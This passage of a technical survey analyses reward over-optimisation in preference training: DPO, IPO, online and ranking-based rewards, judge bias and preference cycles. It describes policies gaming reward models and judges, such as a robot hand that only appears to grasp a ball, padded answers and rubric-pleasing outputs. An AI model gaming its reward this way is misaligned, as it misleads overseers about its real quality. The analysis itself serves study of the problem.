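All these simulations measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues note that their design does not capture a second kind of over-optimisation, which arises because raters' choices can differ from what people really want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would count this as success.

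The riddle shows that the gold model makes mistakes too. At n = 30,000, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge", so a plot of gold scores would show the change from the sponge to the pothole as an improvement.

The choice of evaluator affects how much over-optimisation an experiment detects. Eisenstein and colleagues first checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and then with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more cases in which reinforcement learning had made the responses worse. An evaluator that shares a proxy's training data probably shares some of its errors, and so gives some gamed responses high scores. Gao and colleagues raise a similar worry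 about their own simulation, in which the gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 models and may have shared errors. If so, people would have noticed the decline in quality before it appeared in the gold model's scores.

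## Training directly on comparisons without a separate reward model

In the simulated-judge experiments, policies exploited errors in a separate reward model. Many developers now skip that model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for this, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Over-optimisation persists without the reward model because DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as the scores.

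### How a policy doubles as a reward model

DPO starts from the closed-form optimum for a score r with a KL penalty:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π is the optimal policy, π_ref is the reference policy and Z is the rescaling constant. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Computing Z would require summing over every possible response. But Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so Z cancels. Any policy therefore implies a score for each response, called its implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of how many times as probable the response has become. With β = 0.1, a response that is now 1,000 times as probable as before has an implicit reward of 0.69.

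For a comparison in which response w beat response l, the DPO loss is

loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry curve. The first term in the brackets is the winner's implicit reward and the second is the loser's. The curve σ converts the gap between them into a predicted chance that w wins, and the loss is small when that chance is high. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.693. The coefficient β sets how far the policy must move to express a preference. With β = 0.1, predicting a 73% chance requires the winner's probability relative to the loser's to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000.

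Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. Each pair is weighted by how wrong the current policy is about it. If the policy's implicit rewards already give the winner a 99% chance, the weight is only 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

In the DPO paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. But on a dialogue task, DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training, and the paper left open whether this was over-optimisation.

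### When one response always wins

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified a reason DPO might over-optimise. If one response always beats another, the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is infinite. DPO's optimal policy then never gives the losing response, whatever the value of the KL coefficient β.

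If two responses start out equally likely, β is 0.1, and judges prefer the first 60/40, the score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Dividing by β gives 4.05, so the odds of the first response rise from even to e^4.05, about 58 to 1, and the policy chooses it 98% of the time. If judges prefer it 100/0, the policy chooses it every time.

The low β produces the 98%, and a perfectly fitted reward model followed by ideal reinforcement learning would produce it too. Raising β to 1 brings the policy back to 60%. When the preference is unanimous, no finite β changes the policy.

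Preferences in training data often look unanimous even when people disagree. If a dataset contains one comparison per pair, every observed preference is 100/0. With three comparisons and a true preference of 80/20, all three favour the better response 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model reduces this problem because, in practice, it underfits the preferences and gives finite scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this unintended regularisation. In a small experiment with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair, DPO converged on always giving the top response at every KL coefficient tested.

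A language model trained for one or two passes over its data stops well short of this limit, and the researchers accept that stopping early can hold a model back from it. Their argument shows which way training pushes the model, but how far the model moves depends on the training run.

### A bounded objective

The same paper proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the Bradley–Terry score with a win rate. The policy maximises its expected win rate against responses from a fixed policy, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Since a win rate cannot exceed 100%, the gain from a unanimous preference is finite and τ keeps its effect. The corresponding loss for one comparison is

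loss = (h − 1/(2τ))², where h = ln(π(w)/π(l)) − ln(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l))

The quantity h measures how far training has moved the winner relative to the loser. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, but IPO's loss rises again once h passes a target, which is 5 when τ = 0.1.

In the two-response example with a 60/40 preference, the target gap is 5 for 60% of the comparisons and −5 for the other 40%. The squared error is smallest when the gap equals the weighted average of these targets, 1, which gives the preferred response a probability of 73%. A unanimous preference gives a gap of 5 and a probability of 99.3%.

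| Preference | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 98.3% | 73.1% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 80/20 | 99.9999% | 95.3% | 80% | 57.4% |
| 100/0 | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 62.2% |

DPO's coefficient weighs the KL term against log-odds, while IPO's weighs the same term against win rates, so equal values need not constrain the two policies equally. The important difference is that raising the coefficient changes IPO's policy but not DPO's in the bottom row.

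*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes a drawback of IPO's fixed target. Suppose the reference policy gives the losing response e⁸ times the probability of the winner, which can easily happen when the winner is much longer. With τ = 0.1, a policy that reaches zero loss has closed only 5 nats of this 8-nat gap, so it still gives the loser about 20 times the winner's probability.

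### Over-optimisation within a single pass

Rafailov and others studied over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC. SLiC stops widening the gap between a pair once it reaches a target, but does not narrow the gap if it overshoots. For each method and model size, they tried seven values of β, which produced policies at different KL divergences from the reference policy. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

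With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. At loose settings of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked about a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse as training continued and KL divergence grew. The models had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repeated exposure cannot explain this decline.

The smallest model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO drifted less at the same β and over-optimised less. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' case for a bounded objective, but the smaller models trained with IPO still improved and then declined, so a bound does not fully prevent over-optimisation. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) therefore goes too far in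 stating that IPO resolves DPO's over-optimisation. Its explanation of the problem is the same as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues': DPO's unbounded reward can dominate the KL term.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so neither gave useful warning of over-optimisation. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted the win rates about as well as Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve, so the exact shape of the relationship between KL divergence and win rate remains uncertain. The evidence also comes from fairly small models and an AI judge.

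A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), found the same problem at β = 0.01. Of the earlier methods it tested, only χPO, which adds a stricter measure of drift to the KL divergence, avoided over-optimisation. The paper's proposed fix, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling to weight the comparisons, correcting for the difference between the responses in the dataset and those the current policy would write. A cap on the weights keeps any one comparison from dominating. On a summarisation task, IS-DPO stayed much closer to the reference policy and showed no over-optimisation over two passes. A gold reward model judged the summaries, so the result has the same limits as the other simulations.

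### Why both responses can lose probability

Researchers have repeatedly found that DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. The loss permits this because it depends only on the ratio between them. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner 10%, the loser 10% and all other responses 80%. Here are two policies with exactly the same loss:

| | Winner | Loser | All other responses |
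|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Policy A | 19.8% | 0.2% | 80% |
| Policy B | 0.99% | 0.01% | 99% |

Under both policies, the winner is 99 times as probable as the loser, and with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. Policy B makes the winner a tenth as probable as before and moves the probability to responses that no judge has compared. The IPO loss is also the same for both policies. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this loss limits the gap within a pair but not how far each response moves from its reference probability. Training can end up near policy B when the two responses share much of their wording, because changes that make the loser less likely then tend to make the winner less likely too.

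Preferred responses normally become somewhat less probable during DPO. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate these responses first, so they are typical of what it writes. Any movement away from the reference policy then makes them less probable on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, win rates at first improved as the preferred responses lost probability, and fell only when the loss became large.

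The harm depends on which responses gain probability. The same study gives a minimal example with three responses, where one comparison favours the first over the second and another favours the second over the first. Any policy that assigns these two equal probability has the lowest possible loss, even if it nearly always produces the third response, which appears in neither comparison. The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences. Under each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, the network moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. A separate reward model can also misjudge unseen responses, but a developer can at least use it to score new samples from the policy. In DPO, errors on unseen responses directly change what the policy writes.

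Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. They show that DPO's loss can also be derived from a training problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, each response contributes t ln t to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This contribution is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Lowering the probability of some responses raises the probability of others. The full KL divergence includes those increases, but the restricted penalty omits any outside the dataset.

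The best solution to the restricted problem gives every response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability if at least one unseen response scores as well as those in the data. This condition is very likely to hold when the data contain two responses per prompt. The result shows that DPO's loss does not rule out such a solution, but it does not prove that training will reach one.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t ln t with (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability has not changed. The resulting loss is DPO's with β divided by t for each response. If the winner falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective β becomes ten times as large, and the loss penalises a further fall much more heavily. Pipano and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for four passes over a dataset of Reddit summaries. They report that SquaredPO reduced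 the fall in probability and was more robust to over-optimisation than DPO, with competitive results on standard benchmarks. Their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent the problem, but they do not show that it is sufficient for every model and dataset.

### Collecting fresh comparisons during training

Another remedy is to compare responses from the current policy, so that the data still cover what the policy generates as it changes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an online version of IPO. At each step, the current policy generates two responses, a trained preference model picks the preferred one, and the ordinary IPO loss updates the policy.

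Online sampling changes which responses the policy is compared against, as well as which responses the training data covers. Ordinary IPO rewards a high win rate against a fixed set of responses, while online IPO rewards one against the current policy's own responses. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the optimum of online IPO is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no change to the policy would raise its win rate against the current policy by enough to outweigh the penalty for extra KL divergence.

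Suppose response A beats a weak response C 95% of the time, B beats C only 70% of the time, and B beats A 60% of the time. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and τ = 0.1. Ordinary IPO, with opponents drawn equally from all three, gives A 53%, B 45% and C 2%, because A gains from its easy wins over C. Online IPO draws opponents from the current policy, so C soon becomes a rare opponent and the result depends mostly on how A and B do against each other. A ends up with about 28%, B with 68% and C with 3%. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study such feedback because IPO's formula separates the effect of the sampled opponents from that of the reference policy.

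Fresh comparisons help less with DPO's problem with unanimous preferences. Calandriello and colleagues show that when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum of KL-penalised reward is also a stationary point of online DPO. In the two-response example, a 60/40 preference can therefore still lead the policy to produce the preferred response 98% of the time, and a unanimous preference still pushes it towards always producing that response. The push weakens as training continues because the policy rarely produces the losing response, so few comparisons include it.

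Online training also needs a judge to compare new responses as the policy changes. If the judge is a trained preference model, the policy can again learn to exploit its errors. Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which samples responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, so the responses being compared stay closer to those of the reference policy.

### Distortion with a truthful judge

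Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that more data and an honest judge do not always help. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle. There were 12 possible outcomes, and they calculated the true probabilities by running 80 variations of each push. The model started out accurate, and they then trained it further on comparisons. For each comparison, the simulator drew a real outcome and the judge chose whichever of two candidate descriptions was closer to it. The loss was equivalent to DPO with β = 1 and a reference policy that treats all outcomes equally.

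This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 variations, because an outcome can win comparisons without ever happening. Suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. "Middle" beats "left" when the cube lands on the right, and beats "right" when it lands on the left, because it is closer to where the cube landed. Every pair therefore splits 50/50, and a perfect Bradley–Terry fit gives "middle" a third of the probability.

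Shi and colleagues calculated the optimum of the loss before training and correctly predicted where the model would end up. A different loss, which used the judge's rule to work out what each comparison implied about the real outcome, left at most 1.4 points on outcomes that did not occur. When the model's hazard estimates decided whether the robot should act, the distortion made the robot reject some safe pushes, which lowered utility by 3.2 points per decision under the old risk threshold. Excluding four physically impossible outcomes reduced the average utility loss to less than one point.

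The experiment tested one small model on one simulated task with one judging rule. The model was meant to report frequencies, whereas a chat assistant is meant to favour the responses people prefer. The result is most relevant to models whose probabilities are also used for something else, such as expressing how confident they are.

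## Rewards from ranking a model's responses against each other

GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average. Developers can also base the rewards themselves on a comparison, by having a judge rank the group's responses and giving higher rewards to those ranked higher. This method doesn't need a scorer with a reliable scale. Four research teams published versions of it between August 2025 and May 2026.

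### Four ways to rank a group

The simplest contest is a round robin, in which every response is compared with every other. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. The model generated eight images for each prompt, a judge model picked the better image in each of the 28 pairs, and each image's win rate was its reward. With four prompts per training step, this took 112 judgements, compared with 32 for scoring each image separately. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3, and with 16 images per prompt it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

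The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size, and comparing two long research sessions takes far more computation than comparing two pictures. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba therefore looked for ways to rank responses with less computation. They trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to plan trips and write research reports using search and map tools. The judge, the language model Qwen3-Max, reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer. It compares each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response that comes first.

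They tried five formats on travel planning with groups of eight. The last column gives the trained agent's win rate against plans from strong commercial models.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Each response against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | about 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
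| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The anchor is the response that the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next word. In the Swiss system, each round pairs responses that have the same record. Seeded elimination first ranks the responses by comparing them with the anchor, then runs a knockout that pairs the strongest with the weakest, so that good responses don't eliminate each other early. Zhang and colleagues chose this format because it nearly matched the round robin, and for 16 responses it takes 30 comparisons instead of 120. The test had only 250 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The results clearly separate every format from no reinforcement learning but can hardly rank the best three.

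Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, used knockout tournaments to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports. They sampled eight reports per prompt, paired them at random and gave a point for each win. They repeated the tournament up to eight times with new pairings, added up the points and rescaled them so that the top report earned 1 and the bottom one 0. Each tournament takes seven judge calls, or three in a second version where the judge reads four reports at once and advances two.

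Ranking reports in a tournament made training slower, even when it needed fewer calls. A training run that scored each report separately used eight calls per prompt and took about 11 hours. A run with one knockout bracket used seven calls per prompt but took 60 hours, and a run with a full round robin took 89 hours. The tournaments were probably slower because each call involves several long reports and later rounds must wait for earlier ones.

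*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses without extra judging. An ordinary reward model scores each of eight responses, and the method sorts the responses by score, then discards the scores. The top response receives an advantage of +2, the bottom one −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between.

### The average reward never moves

Suppose a judge compares all six pairs among four responses and picks consistently. The win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Each comparison produces one win, so the responses share six wins out of twelve appearances, and the average is 1/2. The standard deviation is 0.373, which gives the following advantages:

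| Place | Win rate | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | +1.34 | +2 |
| 2nd | 2/3 | +0.45 | +0.67 |
| 3rd | 1/3 | −0.45 | −0.67 |
| 4th | 0 | −1.34 | −2 |

ArenaRL gives the response in place k of a group of N a reward of 1 − (k − 1)/(N − 1), so four ranked responses receive 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Four excellent itineraries get the same rewards as four that all send the visitor to a museum on the day it is closed. Even in the second group, training makes the first-placed itinerary more probable.

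The average reward therefore cannot show whether the policy is getting better or worse. Suppose a judge picks a padded answer over an equally good concise one 60% of the time, and 10% of the policy's answers are padded. A padded answer then wins 59% of its comparisons with the policy's other answers, and a concise one wins 49%. Training favours padding until every answer is padded. Each answer then wins half its comparisons, and the average reward is still 1/2, as it was throughout training.

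The reward curve here is flat by construction, so a developer cannot watch the proxy score rise as in the simulated-judge experiments, where it could also be checked against the gold score. Yang and colleagues note that their tournament reward does not indicate convergence, and they used it only to check that the computation was working. GOPO is an exception because the developer can log the reward model's scores before discarding them. With a pairwise judge, measuring progress requires a fixed opponent, such as a stored set of answers from the reference policy, and preferably a judge other than the one used in training.

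### What ranks protect against

GRPO's division by the standard deviation inflates tiny score gaps, an effect that Wang and colleagues call "illusory advantage" and blame for much of the gaming they saw. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem with language-model judges. As their agent improved, the scores within a group bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge scored the same responses again, the scores shifted by about as much as they differed between responses, so much of the reward was noise.

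Both teams argue that a judge can rank two similar responses more reliably than it can grade each one alone. Choi and colleagues add that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores should be more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

Replacing scores with ranks removes distortions of scale. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but a scorer whose scale flattens near the top gives them 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.905. GRPO's advantages are then about −1.69, 0.21, 0.68 and 0.80, so the best response is reinforced only slightly more than the second best. Ranking restores the even spacing. It also limits the influence of a single extreme score. If seven of eight responses score about the same and one scores far higher, the outlier's advantage is about 2.65. Ranking the eight responses reduces it to 1.53, but the outlier still comes first even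 if its score is an error.

The claim that ranks stop tiny differences from being inflated is weaker, because the top response in a ranking of four receives +1.34, or +2 under GOPO, however small its margin. Choi and colleagues present amplifying small differences as a strength of their method, provided that the order is reliable. If the order is random, the errors largely cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias doesn't cancel. For example, when four answers are equally good and the judge slightly favours length, the longest tends to come first. A bias too small to matter between a good answer and a bad one then decides the whole ranking.

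An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps separate the effect of ranking from the effect of a better judge. They trained three versions of FLUX.1-dev. The first maximised scores from UnifiedReward, a model that scores one image at a time. The second used win rates calculated from those same scores, and the third used a separate judge that compares images directly. On their benchmark of how well images follow the prompt, the original model scored 61.30 and the three versions scored 63.62, 64.32 and 69.46. Converting scores to win rates added 0.70 points, and changing the judge added another 5.14. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relative objective is the main source of stability, because the win-rate version also reduced an unnatural darkening of the images, but most of the improvement in prompt-following came with the new judge.

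### Did gaming fall?

Wang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence of gaming, but much of it consists of example images. Training on the scores of HPSv2, another image reward model, produced oversaturated pictures from about step 160, while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward's scores made the pictures dark. The examples from Pref-GRPO show neither fault. Wang and colleagues did not report a measure of saturation or darkness or ask people to rate the final images for these defects.

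The paper's automatic measures only partly agree with its example images. The HPSv2 version scored lower than the original model on two tests of prompt-following, falling from 61.30 to 58.77 on the paper's own benchmark and from 62.92 to 59.31 on GenEval, but it scored higher on all three independent measures of image quality. The UnifiedReward version, whose example images were dark, beat the original model on every overall measure reported. Either those measures don't detect the darkening or the example images are darker than is typical. In both cases, Pref-GRPO's higher scores on the same measures are weak evidence that it games less.

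With 16 responses per group, the agent trained with ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8% in travel planning, compared with 16.4% for GRPO trained on separate scores. But Qwen3-Max, the training judge, was also one of the two evaluation judges, alongside Claude 4 Sonnet, and Zhang and colleagues report only the average of the two. The average would also be 41.8% if both judges had started at 16.4% and only Qwen3-Max's figure had risen, to 67.2%. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of ranking, because the judge read the whole working process in ArenaRL but only the final answer in the GRPO baseline.

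Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic evaluations agreed with human ones in 73.9% of cases, and took this as a sign that the agent had not merely learned the training judge's preferences. But the figure does not show whether the disagreements mostly favour the trained agent. Gaming would produce disagreements of that kind, and they would make the agent's win rate too high.

The number of valid answers an agent produces doesn't depend on a judge's taste. On research tasks, agents often ran out of room in their context window and produced no valid answer. The ArenaRL agent produced one in 99 of 100 tests, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning and 17 after training with GRPO on separate scores. Zhang and colleagues calculate win rates from valid answers only, which gives 64.3% for ArenaRL, 16.7% before reinforcement learning and 25.2% for GRPO. If missing answers count as losses,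 the rates are about 64%, 5% and 4%, so training with GRPO made the agent slightly worse. The team also reports that a "core business metric" at Amap, Alibaba's map service, rose from 69% to 80% on open-ended planning. This evidence comes from outside the benchmark, but they neither define the metric nor compare ranking with ordinary GRPO on it.

Yang and colleagues came closest to an independent test. They trained every model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, then evaluated the models again with a different judge, Qwen3-30B. The table gives overall scores after the first pass over the training data.

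| Reward during training | Training judge | Unseen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| GRPO, a score for each rubric item | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| GDPO, rubric scores normalised separately | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| Three knockout brackets | 52.28 | 38.71 |
| Four knockout brackets | 46.33 | 43.06 |

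The unseen judge gives every method lower scores, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than how far their scores drop. Among the methods that score responses separately, GRPO with a score for each rubric item ranked best under the training judge and worst under the unseen one. This would be expected if the policy had learned to satisfy the rubric in ways that only the training judge rewarded. All four bracket settings tested stayed ahead of every alternative, which supports the claim that training with tournaments leads to less gaming of the judge. However, both judges come from the same family of models and may share preferences. On a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench-Professional, the rubric-item version was again the best of the separately scored methods, scoring 50.55 points against 52.54 for the best tournament.

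Tournament-GRPO's main advantage is also smaller than it appears. After further training, the best tournament setting scored 55.09 under the training judge. Yang and colleagues report a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest alternative, but they measure it against all-pairs win rates. GDPO scored slightly higher than all-pairs win rates, so the lead is 4.38 points. They tried ten tournament settings with one training run each, and the scores ranged from 46.04 to 55.09, with no consistent trend as the number of brackets changed. Picking the best of ten noisy results inflates the winning score, as in the best-of-sixteen example. The ten settings average 51.81, about one point above GDPO.

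GOPO's results are more about training speed than gaming. In summarisation and chat, OpenAI's GPT-5 usually preferred GOPO's responses to GRPO's at the same training step, with most win rates between 50% and 60%. GOPO also reached GRPO's best reward-model score on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. At that point, its responses won between 50% and 53% of comparisons against the final GRPO model's. Policies with equal reward-model scores were therefore about equal in quality, which gives no sign that ranking made the reward model harder to game. A win rate between two policies also can't show whether both have become worse.

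GOPO's speed may come partly from larger updates. The average squared advantage is 1 in GRPO and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) in GOPO, where G is the group size, which gives 1.71 for a group of eight. Choi and colleagues link these larger updates to the faster growth in KL divergence they observed. Comparing the two methods at the same step therefore means comparing policies at different distances from the reference policy.

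### When one response changes another's reward

A win rate depends on the rest of the group. If a policy replaces one weak response with a strong one, its groupmates lose comparisons that they would have won. GRPO's formula treats such effects in an unexpected way. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantage of response i in a group of K is its reward R_i minus the group's mean, which can be rearranged as

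A_i = ((K − 1)/K) × (R_i − (1/(K − 1)) × sum of the groupmates' rewards)

Training raises or lowers the probability of response i in proportion to A_i. If the groupmates' rewards don't depend on response i, the second term of A_i is a baseline, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. If response i does affect its groupmates' rewards, the term also changes the average direction. GRPO then gives the response's effect on its own reward a weight of 1 and its effect on each groupmate's reward a weight of −1/(K − 1), so it penalises a response for raising its groupmates' rewards.

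Ranking responses within a group can push a policy towards its majority answer even when the reward requires variety. Suppose an ordinary answer earns 1 if its group also contains an unusual answer, and 0 otherwise, while the unusual answer always earns 0. A group of three ordinary answers and one unusual one earns 3 in total, and GRPO gives each ordinary answer an advantage of +0.58 and the unusual one −1.73. In a group of four ordinary answers, all rewards are zero, so the policy doesn't change. The unusual answer can therefore only become rarer, and once it has vanished, every group earns zero.

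A developer who wants to raise the group's total reward needs a different weighting. The gradient of the expected total weights each response by the whole group's total, so a response's effect on a groupmate's reward has a weight of +1. To reduce noise, the developer can subtract a baseline that does not depend on the response, such as the average total of other groups sampled for the same prompt. In the example, groups with an unusual answer earn 3 and groups without one earn 0, so this weighting makes the unusual answer more common while it is rare. It needs more samples, because every response in a group shares the same total and only comparisons between groups are informative.

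The choice matters most for diversity bonuses. Suppose each response in a group of K is rewarded for its average difference from the others. The difference between any two responses then counts towards both their rewards, but GRPO gives it a weight of 1 − 1/(K − 1), whereas optimising the group's total reward would give it a weight of 2. With four responses, GRPO's incentive for diversity is a third as strong as it would be under the total, and with two it disappears.

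Win rates are a special case because their total is always K/2. Each win for response i is a loss for another response in its group, so its advantage simplifies to R_i − 1/2. The negative weight changes nothing here, and the correction would remove the training signal because no response can raise a fixed total. The example therefore gives no reason to expect a collapse in ArenaRL or Pref-GRPO. The example would become relevant if a developer added a diversity bonus to the win rate. Tournament-GRPO adds a reward for correct formatting, but each response earns it independently of the others.

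### Going round in circles

On average, a response's win rate within its group equals its win rate against the current policy, so the opponent changes whenever the policy does. If the judge's preferences contain a cycle, training can continue indefinitely without progress.

Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and that the policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 45% and C wins 55%. C does best because it usually beats A, the most common response, so training shifts probability to C. Once C is the most common response, B does best, and once B is the most common, A does best again.

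In a simple model of training, each response's probability grows at a rate proportional to how far its win rate exceeds 50%. In this cycle, the three excesses always add up to zero, so the product of the three probabilities stays constant and the policy moves around a closed loop back to its starting mixture. Real training takes steps of finite size. If each step multiplies a probability by the exponential of its response's excess win rate and then rescales, the product shrinks a little each time. The loops widen, and the policy spends long periods giving the same response almost every time.

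A developer who tests each checkpoint against an earlier one could mistake this cycle for steady improvement. A policy that nearly always gives C wins about 70% of comparisons with an earlier one that nearly always gave A. A later policy that gives B beats the C policy by the same margin, and the next policy beats the B policy by giving A again, so after three wins the developer is back at the first policy. Testing every checkpoint against the same opponent would show the win rate rising and falling from one checkpoint to the next.

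The effect of a cycle within a group depends on the contest format. If response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a round robin of these three gives each a win rate of 1/2, and the group has no effect on training. A knockout always produces a winner. If the group also includes a response D that loses to all three, the first-round draw alone decides which response training reinforces. C wins the tournament if A meets B first, B wins if A meets C, and A wins if A meets D.

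An example in *Tournament-GRPO* shows how inconsistent the results can be. Eight responses were entered in two knockout tournaments, and the highest combined total was 3 points. Winning a tournament of eight takes three victories, so a different response won each time, and each winner lost its first match in the other tournament. Under a single consistent ranking, the best response would have won both. The inconsistency may come from a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or from the judge's sensitivity to the order of the responses. Repeating the tournament with new draws averages out some of this but requires more judge calls.

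### Aiming for an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, still makes sense as a goal when preferences are cyclic. Online IPO also trains towards one, but with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of its comparisons with any other policy, according to the judge. In the symmetric cycle, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each.

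Training towards such a policy is called Nash learning. It usually relies on a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that the first response is preferred. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these predictions can represent a cycle.

The equilibrium can differ sharply from a ranking by average win rate. Suppose response A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. A's average win rate against the other two is 65%, C's is 45% and B's is 40%, so A ranks clearly first. But the equilibrium policy gives C 57% of the time, A 29% and B 14%, because a policy that always gave A would lose 60% of the time to one that always gave C.

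Repeatedly rewarding the winners of the latest contest is not enough to reach the equilibrium. In the simple model of the symmetric cycle, the policy never settles at the equilibrium, but its average over a full loop equals it. A developer could approximate that average by choosing at random among stored checkpoints, but this is cumbersome with large models. Averaging the checkpoints' weights does not generally average the probabilities they assign to responses.

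The alternative is to keep the KL penalty, as Calandriello and colleagues did in online IPO. The penalty can damp the circling, but it also changes where the policy ends up, because responses that the reference policy rarely gives stay rarer than they would be in the original game. A weaker penalty can bring the policy closer to the unpenalised equilibrium, but the circling then takes longer to die out.

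Preference models also have practical drawbacks. A reward model can score eight responses in eight evaluations, while a general preference model needs 28 to compare every pair. Preference models also don't give each response a single score, which makes large datasets harder to filter. And because an equilibrium can be a mixture of responses, two users who ask the same question may randomly receive different kinds of answer, even if one kind would suit both.

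Finding an equilibrium also does not correct the judge's bias. If padded answers beat concise ones 60% of the time, there is no cycle, and without a penalty the equilibrium policy always pads. A 51% preference leads to the same result, because only the direction of the preference matters when one kind of response beats every other. The policy that always pads is still guaranteed to win at least half of all comparisons.

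## Models that rank one another's answers

Tournament rewards usually come from a separate judge model. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which the contestants are also the judges. Each node, a computer running a language model, answers the user's question, and the nodes then compare one another's answers to choose the one the user receives. The network therefore needs no central judge, but a mistaken belief that several models share can affect both the answers and the votes.

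### How Fortytwo picks an answer

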